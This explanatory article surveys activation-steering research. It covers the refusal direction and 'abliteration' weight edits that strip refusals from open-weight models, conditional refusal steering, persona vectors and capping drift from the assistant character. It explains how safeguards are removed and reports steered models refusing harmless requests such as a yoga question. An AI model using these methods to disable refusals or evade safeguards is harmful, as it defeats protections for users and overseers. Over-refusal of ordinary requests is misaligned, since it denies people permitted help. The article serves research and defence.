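# Activation steering as a safety control and as a misuse tool

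## How activation steering works and who can use it

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by altering the numbers the model computes while it runs, without retraining the model or changing the user's prompt. A researcher looks for a direction in those numbers that goes with some behaviour, such as honesty or refusing a request, and then pushes the computation along that direction or keeps it from going there. The arithmetic is the same either way, so a developer can use it to make a model refuse dangerous requests, and a stranger with access to the running model can use it to stop those refusals.

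*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) traces activation steering to two 2023 papers. Turner and colleagues added vectors to a model's internal state, and Zou and colleagues applied the idea to a range of safety-relevant traits under the name "representation engineering".

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

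A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the ones before. The model uses the last token's list from the final layer to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

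Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing a text. They exist only during that processing, and a different text produces different ones. They are easy to confuse with weights, which are numbers that are set during training and stay the same from one request to the next.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a running total for each token called the residual stream. This total is a list of numbers, from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that each layer reads from and adds its results to. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from other tokens, and the other part transforms what is already there. At any depth, a token's stream equals its starting values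 plus everything the earlier layers have added. GPT-3 had 96 of these layers. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so a change made halfway through can still reach the output.

A list of two numbers is a point on a plane, and a list of ten thousand is a point in a space of ten thousand dimensions, which also has directions. Researchers have found that many concepts people can name, including truthfulness, sentiment and refusal, correspond roughly to directions in this space. This is an empirical pattern, and its exceptions affect how well steering works.

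### Finding a steering vector

Researchers usually compute a steering vector from two sets of texts that differ in one respect. They run the model on both sets, record the activations at the same place in the network, average each set, and subtract one average from the other. The result is called the "difference in means". Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this method with harmful and harmless instructions in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, and most later work on removing refusals derives from their paper.

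Suppose each activation has only two numbers. If the harmful texts average (5, 6) and the harmless ones (2, 2), the difference is (3, 4). Its length is 5, and dividing by the length gives the unit direction (0.6, 0.8). The direction shows which way the two groups differ. The length measures how far apart they are, which makes it a natural reference for choosing how strongly to steer.

Averaging does most of the work here. Any one harmful request differs from any one harmless request in topic, length and wording as well as in harmfulness. Over many texts those accidents mostly cancel, and what remains is whatever differs consistently between the sets. (If every harmful example happened to be a question and every harmless one a command, the vector would pick up that difference too.)

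A direction can also come from a classifier or a sparse autoencoder. Herbster and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of activation apart and used its weights as the direction, which was close to the difference in means. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained tool that breaks activations into many directions, each meant to stand for one concept.

None of these guarantees a vector that works. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested vectors on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. The average effect was often in the intended direction, but the effect varied widely between questions. Earlier studies had also found inputs on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect. Vectors were more reliable when the activation differences between paired examples pointed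 in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations were well separated along the steering direction. Braun's explanation is that a straight line is sometimes a poor fit for how the model represents a behaviour. Each behaviour therefore needs its own test, because success in steering one is little evidence that another will be easy to steer.

### Adding, ablating and capping

Suppose a token's activation is h = (4, 3), and r = (0.6, 0.8) is the unit direction from above. We find the component of h along r by multiplying the entries pairwise and adding the results, which gives 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8. The three common steering operations differ only in what they do to this component.

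Addition adds a fixed multiple of r to the activation. Adding 2r, which is (1.2, 1.6), to (4, 3) gives (5.2, 4.6) and raises the component along r from 4.8 to 6.8. Subtracting 2r would lower it to 2.8.

Directional ablation removes the whole component along r. Subtracting 4.8r, or (2.88, 3.84), leaves (1.12, −0.84). The component along r is now 0, since 1.12 × 0.6 − 0.84 × 0.8 = 0. The part of the activation at right angles to r is unchanged, so later layers can still use it, but they get no information from the component along r.

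Capping sets a limit and acts only when the activation crosses it. With a ceiling of 3, the component of 4.8 is 1.8 too high, so the operation subtracts 1.8r and gives (2.92, 1.56), whose component is exactly 3. A limit can also be a floor. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, introduced the method in that form, along a direction that separates a model's default assistant character from the other characters it can play. Their rule, with τ for the floor and ⟨h, r⟩ for the component, replaces h by

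h − r · min(⟨h, r⟩ − τ, 0)

and swapping min for max turns the floor into a ceiling. In the example a floor of 3 would change nothing, because 4.8 already lies above it.

Suppose a second token has activation (1, 0.5), so its component along r is 1. Adding 2r raises that component to 3, ablation again sets it to 0, and the ceiling of 3 leaves it at 1. Addition shifts every token by the same amount, whether or not it needs correcting. Herbster and colleagues found that uniform addition damaged general capabilities more than methods that first check whether a token has crossed a threshold.

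Someone has to set the threshold for the cap. Lu and colleagues based theirs on the spread of components in a large collection of the model's own responses. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compared other languages and found that the thresholds Lu and colleagues had set in English did not work for them. If a language's ordinary activations are below the English threshold, the cap would keep correcting text that has nothing wrong with it.

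### From a temporary change to a permanent one

The ablation described so far works only while extra code modifies the model's activations at every layer and for every token. Arditi and colleagues proved that editing the weights once has exactly the same effect.

This is because the residual stream is a sum. Suppose a layer is about to add (2, 1) to it. That contribution has a component of 2 along r, and removing that component leaves (0.8, −0.6). The component of a sum is the sum of the components, so if every contribution is changed this way, including the token's starting list, the total also has a component of 0 along r. Run-time ablation would then have nothing to remove.

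A contribution comes from multiplying some input t by a weight matrix W. Ablating the result gives

Wt − r(rᵀWt) = (W − rrᵀW)t

where rᵀ is r written as a row, so that rᵀWt is just the component of the contribution along r. The bracket on the right contains no t. It does not depend on the text at all, so anyone holding the weights can calculate it once and store it in place of W. This is a projection: it flattens everything the matrix can write onto the space at right angles to r. For the equivalence to be exact, the edit has to cover everything that writes to the stream, because a single matrix left as it was would let the component back in.

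People who publish models edited this way call the procedure abliteration. An abliterated model is an ordinary model file that runs in ordinary software with no steering code, and people can download and use it without knowing what a residual stream is.

The run-time version's one remaining advantage is that the user can switch it off. The software engineer Goedecke, in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again*, reports a remark by the programmer antirez that weight edits can damage a model's abilities more than run-time steering does. This can be right when the user steers only on requests the model would otherwise refuse. If the same ablation is applied all the time, the two methods are mathematically identical and do equal damage.

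Adding the same vector for every token is equivalent to adding a constant, which can also be built into the weights. Capping depends on the current activation, so no fixed matrix can reproduce it, and it needs code that runs alongside the model.

### How steering compares with other controls

*AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods of control by where they act. Prompting changes the model's input text, fine-tuning changes its weights through further training, and steering changes its state for a single run. Input and output filters are usually separate classifiers that read the request or the answer and block it without changing the model. Herbster and colleagues argue that steering fills a gap between filters and retraining, because filters that screen for malicious prompts miss misbehaviour with other causes, and retraining requires the developer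 to foresee the problem.

Steering has a mediocre record as a general means of control, though. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two small Gemma models that had to work a given concept into their answers. No steering method beat a well-written prompt at expressing the concept without also doing more harm elsewhere. In one comparison on the smaller model, the prompt raised the concept score by 0.96 points on a two-point scale and lowered fluency by 0.01, while steering with difference in means raised the concept score by 0.31 and lowered fluency by 0.26. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also found prompting better overall, but steering matched or beat it on the most coarsely specified behaviours.

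These benchmarks do not show that steering is a weak tool for misuse, because they measure behaviours that a user can simply ask for. Models are trained to keep refusing certain requests even when users press them to comply. Goedecke, who is otherwise sceptical of steering, notes in a postscript that readers named refusal removal as the clearest case of something steering can do and prompting cannot.

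### Who can steer a model

Steering a model requires changing its internal activations while it runs. Only the provider can do this with a hosted model, because users just send text and get text back. CTC at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* defines a closed model as one that people can reach only through the developer's interface, and that the developer can update, restrict, withdraw and monitor for who uses it and for what. Goedecke writes that only OpenAI could find or expose steering vectors for its GPT-5.5.

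Some providers have made exceptions and let customers steer hosted models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek*, Anthropic offered interested developers access to a subset of the internal features of its Claude models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, released a hosted service through which customers could inspect and steer open-weight Llama models. In both cases, the company hosting the model decided which features to expose and could withdraw access. Some providers also sell fine-tuning of hosted models. Researchers have used that service to weaken safeguards, but it does not give customers direct control over the activations.

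Anyone who holds the weights of an open-weight model has the same access to it as a provider. They can read every activation, steer in any direction, reverse the developer's steering, or edit the weights and share the result. The developer also cannot undo the release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. When an April 2025 update made the hosted GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do this with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month.

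If a developer ships a steering safeguard with the weights, such as a cap that keeps the model in its assistant character, the safeguard is code in the software that runs the model, and a user can run the model without it. Casper and colleagues call such external safeguards trivial to disable, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists deleting protective code among the ways malicious actors can remove an open model's safeguards. Writing the steering into the weights before release would make it somewhat harder to remove, because the user would have to find and subtract the added vector or fine-tune the model. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards.

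Hardware is the main practical limit on who can use activation steering. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that serving and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, and they infer that the misuse risk at the frontier lies mostly with well-resourced actors. But a model has to be edited only once, which weakens this limit. Tse and colleagues warn that a single modified copy can reach many users, and those users can rent the computing power from a cloud provider.

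## The refusal direction experiment

The dual-use question about steering goes back to an experiment that Arditi and colleagues published in 2024. They studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found a direction that controlled refusal. Adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, and ablating it made the model answer harmful ones.

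### Adding and removing the direction

The team computed the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions, using fewer than 200 of each. They did this at every layer and at several token positions, then kept the candidate vector that did best on held-out instructions. Ablating the vector had to stop refusals, adding it had to cause them, and the model's other behaviour had to change as little as possible. The "single direction" in the paper's title was therefore selected from many candidates for each model. The result shows that one direction can be enough to control refusal, but not that refusal has only one.

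To test addition, the team gave the models 100 harmless instructions that they would normally follow. With the vector added, the models refused them. For example, when asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not help because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

The ablation test used 100 harmful instructions. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them, while the ablated models refused far fewer and produced unsafe text. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". This search would not count an incoherent answer as a refusal, so they also used a second model to classify whether each answer was harmful.

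The paper also reports how often six of the models complied with 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark for attacks on safety training. For this test, the team used abliteration, the permanent weight edit, and ran the edited models with and without the default system prompt, the standing text that software places ahead of the user's message.

| Model | Unmodified | Edited | Edited, no system prompt |
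|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

On the two smaller Qwen models, this edit did about as well as an attack that optimises a separate string of text for every request. The Llama 2 models appear much more resistant, but only with the system prompt. Llama 2's prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal, though further tests suggested that the wording did not fully explain the difference. The last column matters most for an open-weight model, because whoever runs the model decides whether to use a system prompt. Even in that column, the edit failed by the benchmark's criteria on between a fifth and two fifths of the requests.

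The paper reports minimal effects on other capabilities. The main exception is TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) repeated the ablation on seven models, six of them newer, and TruthfulQA scores fell by between 3.0 and 8.3 points. A drop of that size matters, but it would not deter someone who wants a model that answers everything.

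### Why so little holds refusal in place

Safety training is expensive, so it seems odd that refusal, its main visible product, can depend on one direction. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), the post that announced the result, offers a partial explanation. The team had first tried to trace a "refusal circuit" through individual components of the network, but learned little. A footnote cites research suggesting that fine-tuning refines existing circuits, or nudges activations towards regions that already produce the wanted behaviour, rather than building new circuits.

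On this account, the model gets most of what it needs in pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns from huge amounts of text. Safety training then only has to connect an existing representation of harmful requests to a particular way of answering. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, an exploratory study of saved copies of one model from different stages of training, fits this account. Directions from late in pretraining already steered the finished chat model in the expected way, but only modestly. Directions from any stage after pretraining worked much better, so later training also contributes.

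The post's hypothesis is that many different harmful requests lead to the same intermediate feature, and that once this feature is present the model writes in a refusing mode. A request for malware and a request for a defamatory article have little in common, but the trained response to both is an apology and a refusal. One shared signal is enough to produce that response, so there is little pressure during training to develop a separate mechanism for each kind of harm. The shared signal also means that a single edit can disable refusals for all of these requests.

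The same account explains why ablating the refusal direction does little damage to other abilities. A model learns to write code or explain chemistry mostly in pretraining, and those abilities do not depend on the signal that triggers a refusal. Ablation also removes only one of the residual stream's dimensions, of which Qwen 2.5 14B has 5,120. But the small size of the change can't be the whole reason, because Wollschläger and colleagues found that in many models, especially the Qwen 2.5 family, most candidate difference-in-means directions did too much damage to be usable. Removing Arditi and colleagues' direction does little damage partly because they selected it for that.

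### Several directions, or a cone of them

In the 2024 post, the team also argued that refusal is one-dimensional, which is a stronger claim than that one direction is enough. When they plotted the activations, harmful and harmless instructions separated along a single axis, and they took this as strong evidence. But the plot shows where the two groups differ most, so it can't rule out other directions that also control refusal but contribute little to that difference.

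Wollschläger and colleagues searched for such directions by starting from a random direction, rather than averaging activations, and adjusting it step by step until it met three conditions. Adding more of it had to increase refusal, ablating it had to make the model answer harmful requests, and ablating it on harmless requests had to change nothing. The resulting directions removed refusals about as well as the difference in means, and they lowered TruthfulQA performance by 40% less on average.

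They then searched for regions of directions that work, and found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. A cone is everything you can get by mixing a few basis directions in amounts that are zero or positive. With two basis directions, it is the wedge between them. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions increased, and larger Qwen models supported more dimensions than smaller ones.

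The directions in a cone could still all act through one mechanism, even if they are perpendicular, because later layers mix what earlier layers wrote. When the researchers ablated one direction, a perpendicular one also weakened in later layers. They therefore looked for directions where ablating one leaves the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. They found several, each generally less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, the harmful compliance rate rose with each additional direction they ablated, and ablating four or more together raised it above the rate for the difference-in-means direction. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain. This is good evidence for more than one mechanism, although the researchers optimised every direction towards the same target answers, which they had generated using the original direction. They also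 cite Pan and colleagues, who found multiple independent refusal directions at about the same time.

Removing one direction may have such a large effect, even if there are several refusal mechanisms, because refusal depends on the sum of their contributions. The difference in means would then capture enough of that sum that the rest seldom triggers a refusal. Nobody has shown this directly, but it would also explain why some refusals survive the edit.

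### Recognising harm and refusing

The name "refusal direction" was chosen for convenience. According to the 2024 post, the direction might represent "harm" or "danger", or no concept a person could name. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*.

The researchers compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. The informative cases were those where the model mistakenly accepted a harmful instruction or refused a harmless one. Activations for the harmful instructions it accepted grouped with those for other harmful instructions at the first position, but with those for other accepted instructions at the second. So information about harm appears first, and the decision to accept or refuse appears a few tokens later. In Llama 2, the harmfulness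 and refusal directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues instead asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not change it. They concluded that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgement of harm.

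A reader of the researchers' online summary objected that "No" in this test is an answer, not a refusal. The researchers largely agreed, and said that the direction may work in a shallow way, by bringing out the words models have learned to use in refusals. The cake example is weak evidence because "No" is both the correct answer and a typical refusal word. A second example, on the researchers' slides, is stronger evidence. For a request to make a bomb, the correct answer is "Certainly", but the refusal direction changed it to "No". A direction that represented danger should have made "Certainly" more likely.

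Later work supports the split, including *HARC* (2026), which also treats harmfulness and refusal as separable directions. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary across categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) trained simple classifiers that identified individual subcategories of harm with high accuracy. The 2024 hypothesis requires roughly this structure, in which many representations of harm feed a much narrower signal to refuse.

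A model can therefore stop refusing and still represent a request as harmful internally. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreak prompts suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong. The harmfulness signal also stayed largely unchanged when they fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. A detector built on that signal reached 75% accuracy on prompts that use persuasion to jailbreak Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier. A provider can run the detector on every request, but someone running a modified model on their own hardware would not install it.

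### When a direction is not a dial

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives counterexamples to two assumptions behind most of this research: that adding more of a vector produces more of the behaviour, and that adding two vectors together produces both behaviours. These assumptions are specific forms of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards one of four different tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment, depending only on the strength at which he adds it. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third.

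A critic could object that Hewitt designed these vectors to misbehave, and that a difference in means is more natural. Hewitt replies that an average of activations in a high-dimensional space is a strange object too, and that trained vectors generally steer better. He invites anyone who thinks the distinction matters to define "natural" precisely. He does not deny that some directions behave linearly in some contexts, but he warns against relying on it and recommends strong evaluations of whatever intervention people use.

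Refusal does seem to change steadily with the strength of the refusal direction over the range that researchers have tested. Wollschläger and colleagues made steady scaling one of their criteria, and directions from their cones met it. But Hewitt's result means that a defender who adds the direction can't use tests at one strength to infer what happens at double that strength, or alongside a second steering vector, so each combination needs its own test. Zhao and colleagues' findings raise another problem. If the vector mostly promotes refusing words, adding it will make the model refuse more requests of every kind, as in the yoga example, without improving its ability to tell which ones are dangerous.

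An attacker has an easier task than a defender because ablation sets one component to zero, so it does not depend on the effect growing smoothly with strength. The attacker also needs only one direction that works on the requests they care about, and can test candidates until they find it, whereas the defender's setting has to work on requests nobody has tried yet. If refusal has several mechanisms, some refusals will survive a single ablation, but Wollschläger and colleagues' results suggest that removing more directions would eliminate many of those. Some defences therefore train models to hide the refusal direction or spread it out, leaving no single easy target.

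### The decision to publish

The 2024 post defends publication mainly by arguing that the method added no new risk. Researchers had already shown that a little fine-tuning on harmful examples cheaply undoes safety training, and the developer of every model in the study had also released a base version without safety training. The team thought the result was scientifically important as evidence of how brittle current safety training is. They hoped it would inform decisions about whether to release the weights of more powerful models and lead to more robust training methods.

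Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, wrote in a later comment on *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* that he had assumed anyone who wanted a model without refusals would just fine-tune one. "I was wrong on that one", he writes, because there was real demand for an easier and cheaper method, and other people wrote libraries and tutorials for it. He counted about 5,000 models with "abliterated" in their names on the sharing platform Hugging Face. He still thinks that such models would have existed anyway and that the paper's influence on research outweighs its other effects, though he does not know whether greater awareness of fragile safeguards changed anything.

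The original argument was strongest for determined attackers and barely covered anyone else. Fine-tuning was already possible in 2024, but more people can use a method that needs no training and no examples of harmful answers. It is hard to say how much harm this has added, since some of those people would otherwise have downloaded a fine-tuned model.

Arditi has become less certain. "I honestly feel a bit torn," he told Stokel-Walker (2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models…*). According to 何's Chinese-language account of that article (2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*), he wants a middle way between models fully controlled by their developer and models with almost every restriction removed. He suggests research into letting users customise a model without removing all of its safeguards.

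## Steering used to make models safer

Adding the refusal direction to every request makes a model refuse harmless ones, such as listing the benefits of yoga. A developer who wants to use steering as a safeguard therefore has to decide when to apply it, as well as what to add. Researchers have tried applying it to certain requests, to certain tokens, to everything, and only during training. This choice accounts for much of the difference in side effects between these methods.

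### Refusing only certain requests

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2025) pairs the refusal vector with a condition vector, which detects what a request is about. The software adds the refusal vector only if the request matches the condition.

To build the condition vector for the rule "if the request is hate speech, refuse", the team started with 1,200 ordinary instructions and had a language model rewrite each one to involve hate speech, sexual content, a legal opinion, a health consultation or the planning of a crime. They compared the activations for 700 hate-speech prompts with those for 3,500 prompts from the other categories, including the original instructions, and extracted the direction that best separated the two groups. Because all the categories came from the same instructions, incidental differences in subject and wording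 should mostly cancel out.

To build the refusal vector, the team instead took harmless instructions and followed each with the opening words of either a refusal or a compliant answer. The vector therefore captures how the model answers rather than whether it judges a request harmful. This distinction fits the later finding by Zhao and colleagues that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately.

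When a request arrives, the software checks how closely its activation h lines up with the condition vector c, and then applies

h ← h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · α · v

Here v is the refusal vector, α is the steering strength, and proj_c h is the part of h along c. The function sim is cosine similarity, and f equals 1 if the similarity passes a threshold and 0 otherwise.

Suppose c points along (0.6, 0.8) and the threshold is 0.5. A hateful request with activation (4, 3) has a component of 4.8 along c and a length of 5, so the similarity is 4.8 / 5 = 0.96 and the switch turns on. A request for a recipe with activation (4, −2) has a component of 0.8 and a length of about 4.47. Its similarity is 0.18, so the switch stays off and the model runs as usual. (In practice the team also passes the projection through a squashing function, which made the results more predictable.)

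The software runs the check once, at a single layer, while the model reads the prompt. If the check is positive, the software adds the refusal vector at separately chosen layers for every token of the answer. Because the check isn't repeated, it can't detect harmful content that first appears partway through the answer.

For the main test, the team used a broader condition, "harmful", built from about 4,000 generated prompts in 45 categories of harm. They tried it on seven models, using 450 harmful and 500 harmless requests that they had not used to build the vectors. The table gives the percentage of requests each model refused.

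| Model | Harmful: unmodified | Harmful: always steered | Harmful: conditional | Harmless: unmodified | Harmless: always steered | Harmless: conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo SFT 7B | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr Beta 7B | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
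| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |

Always-on steering makes most of these models refuse nearly everything, so it is useless as a product. Steering only when the condition is met prevents almost all of the refusals of harmless requests and keeps most of the added refusals of harmful ones. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained heavily for safety, refused 88.4% of the same harmful requests and 3.0% of the harmless ones. Conditional steering brought several models with less safety training close to those rates without retraining, and most of the experiments took under an hour to reproduce. It did little for the larger Qwen model, which already refused most of the harmful requests.

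The harmless requests, though, were easy everyday instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro. A detector can pass that test and still fail on a harmless question that sounds dangerous. The harmful training prompts were also variations on the benchmark's own prompts, so the test was close to the training data. The results show that a condition can separate clear cases, but they are much weaker evidence about borderline ones, where over-refusal usually becomes a problem.

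Developers can combine conditions, for example to refuse either hate speech or legal questions, and can also reverse one. Adding the refusal vector whenever a request is *not* about health produces a health assistant that declines everything else. Reversed rules also worked on kinds of request absent from training, including gambling and malware, because the model refuses anything that doesn't match the allowed topic. They worked better for topics that are clearly distinct from the others, such as hate speech, than for less distinct ones, such as legal opinions.

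The same code can subtract the refusal vector instead of adding it, and Lee and colleagues showed that this removes refusals for one chosen category. This selectivity is just as useful for misuse, because someone could switch off a model's refusals only for the subject they care about and leave its other behavior intact.

### Amplifying a refusal feature

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to find features to steer. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) trained one on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that had already had extensive safety training. Their autoencoder had 24,576 features and used only 32 of them to describe each activation.

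To find a feature for refusal, the researchers gave the model one plainly dangerous request, which it refused, and listed the fewer than 100 features that were active in at least two tokens of its reply. They then amplified each feature separately, measured how often the model refused, and kept the one with the strongest and most consistent effect. Although this feature came from a single refusal, amplifying it increased refusals across many kinds of harm, which is consistent with the idea that different harms act through one narrow signal.

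The researchers steered the model by holding that feature at a high constant value for every token, whatever the request. They tried a moderate and a strong setting and compared both with a system prompt that told the model to think about safety first. All figures below are percentages.

| Phi-3 Mini | Unmodified | Safety prompt | Moderate steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused (WildGuard) | 58.3 | 69.5 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
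| Safe requests refused (WildGuard) | 6.0 | 18.1 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9 | 29.4 | 42.7 | 32.6 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8 | 68.0 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5 | 83.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

Steering greatly increased refusals but also badly damaged the model. With strong steering, its MMLU score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, and it picked option C much more often than any other. Even moderate steering lowered the MMLU score by about ten points and made the model refuse two in five safe requests. The safety prompt was less effective on single requests but slightly more effective than strong steering against multi-turn attacks, in which the user works towards a harmful request over several messages. It barely affected general ability.

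The benchmark scores fell in every group of subjects, including mathematics. The researchers found no refusals to answer the benchmark questions, so refusals don't explain the drop. When they instead amplified an unrelated feature, one that makes the model talk about Western philosophy, general ability could fall even further. The loss therefore seems to come from forcing any one feature to be active all the time, rather than from making the model safer. In a first test on Llama 3.1 8B, refusals of unsafe requests similarly rose from 60% to 80% while the MMLU score fell from 68% to 59%.

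O'Brien and colleagues concluded that the technique would not be ready for practical use until researchers understood and addressed these losses. They mainly suggested steering only when necessary, perhaps when a separate classifier is unsure about a request. Lee and colleagues had already built something similar with a condition vector. Later work has mostly taken this approach, reducing the losses by changing when steering acts, without finding a cleaner refusal feature.

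The autoencoder may also be unnecessary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) steered with the vectors that individual neurons already write to the residual stream, and these worked about as well as trained methods. Each neuron adds its fixed vector in proportion to how active it is, so it already resembles a conditional steering vector. This approach avoids training an autoencoder, but O'Brien and colleagues were concerned about a different problem.

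### Character traits, during and after training

Refusing harmful requests is only part of what developers mean by safety, since a model can also flatter users or invent facts when answering harmless ones. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) applied steering to such traits, mainly sycophancy, hallucination and "evil" (the researchers' term), in two open-weight models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

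The persona vector method needs only a trait's name and description. Software generates prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite, and the vector is the difference between the model's mean activations for the two sets of responses. The vector can also help predict the character of a response, because it becomes active before the model starts responding.

The researchers trained models on data that produced bad traits, sometimes unexpectedly. Training on wrong answers to mathematics problems, for instance, made a model more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to invent facts. After training, they first tried subtracting the relevant persona vector whenever the model ran. This reversed the traits but lowered general ability, much as constant steering did in the 2024 work.

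Anthropic then added the "evil" vector during training. Training changes the weights to make the examples more likely, so examples that call for a nastier character move the weights towards one. When the steering vector already supplies that character, the weights change less, and the character goes away when the developer stops adding the vector. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine. The method kept the traits from developing and lowered MMLU scores little or not at all.

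Preventative steering therefore avoids the drawback of steering after training, but it can't correct a model during a conversation that is going wrong. It helps a developer who is about to train on suspect data and knows which trait to guard against. The benefit is in the weights, so the released model keeps it without running any steering code.

### Capping drift from the assistant character

Conversations sometimes go wrong without anyone attacking the model, and Lu and colleagues traced some of these failures to the model drifting away from its usual character. They had three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average activation for each role. Each model's "assistant axis" is its average activation when it answers as itself, minus the average over the roles it fully played.

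In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the assistant end of the axis while helping with code or writing. They moved away from it when users disclosed emotional distress or pressed them about their own consciousness. The latest user message predicted a model's position well but predicted the change from the previous turn poorly. A request for a checklist could therefore bring a model that had drifted back toward the assistant end.

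Distance from the assistant end of the axis correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with the rate of harmful answers to a follow-up question. Angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives worse advice. Models near the assistant end very rarely answered harmfully, which makes a floor on this axis a sensible safeguard.

The team tested several floors and found the best trade-off at the 25th percentile of all the components they had recorded, from both role-play and ordinary answers. The average ordinary answer falls near that floor, so the cap must adjust a fair share of normal text, usually by a small amount. The cap also had to act at several neighbouring layers at once to have a useful effect, about an eighth of the layers in Qwen and a fifth in Llama.

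The main test paired harmful questions with prompts that assign the model a villainous persona, in 1,100 combinations. The three models gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of the questions without such a prompt, and to between 65.3% and 88.5% with one. Capping, which the team tested on Qwen and Llama, cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without reducing performance on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings slightly raised a few of those scores.

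This is a much better trade-off than O'Brien and colleagues got in 2024, but the 60% is a relative reduction. Cutting a rate of 65% by 60% leaves about 26%, so at least a quarter of these jailbreaks would still have worked on a capped model. The researchers also chose the floor and the layers using the same kinds of jailbreaks and benchmarks they report results on, and results selected this way tend to look somewhat better than they would on new tests.

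The case studies are less exposed to this problem because the team replayed whole conversations with the chosen settings. In one, a user's family was worried about them, and uncapped Qwen told the user they were "touching the edges of something real". The capped model hedged and did not reinforce the delusion. In another, uncapped Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version treated the wish as dangerous and encouraged the user to seek other people. These are single conversations with simulated users, but they involve harm that a filter for malicious requests would probably miss, since the user asks for nothing forbidden.

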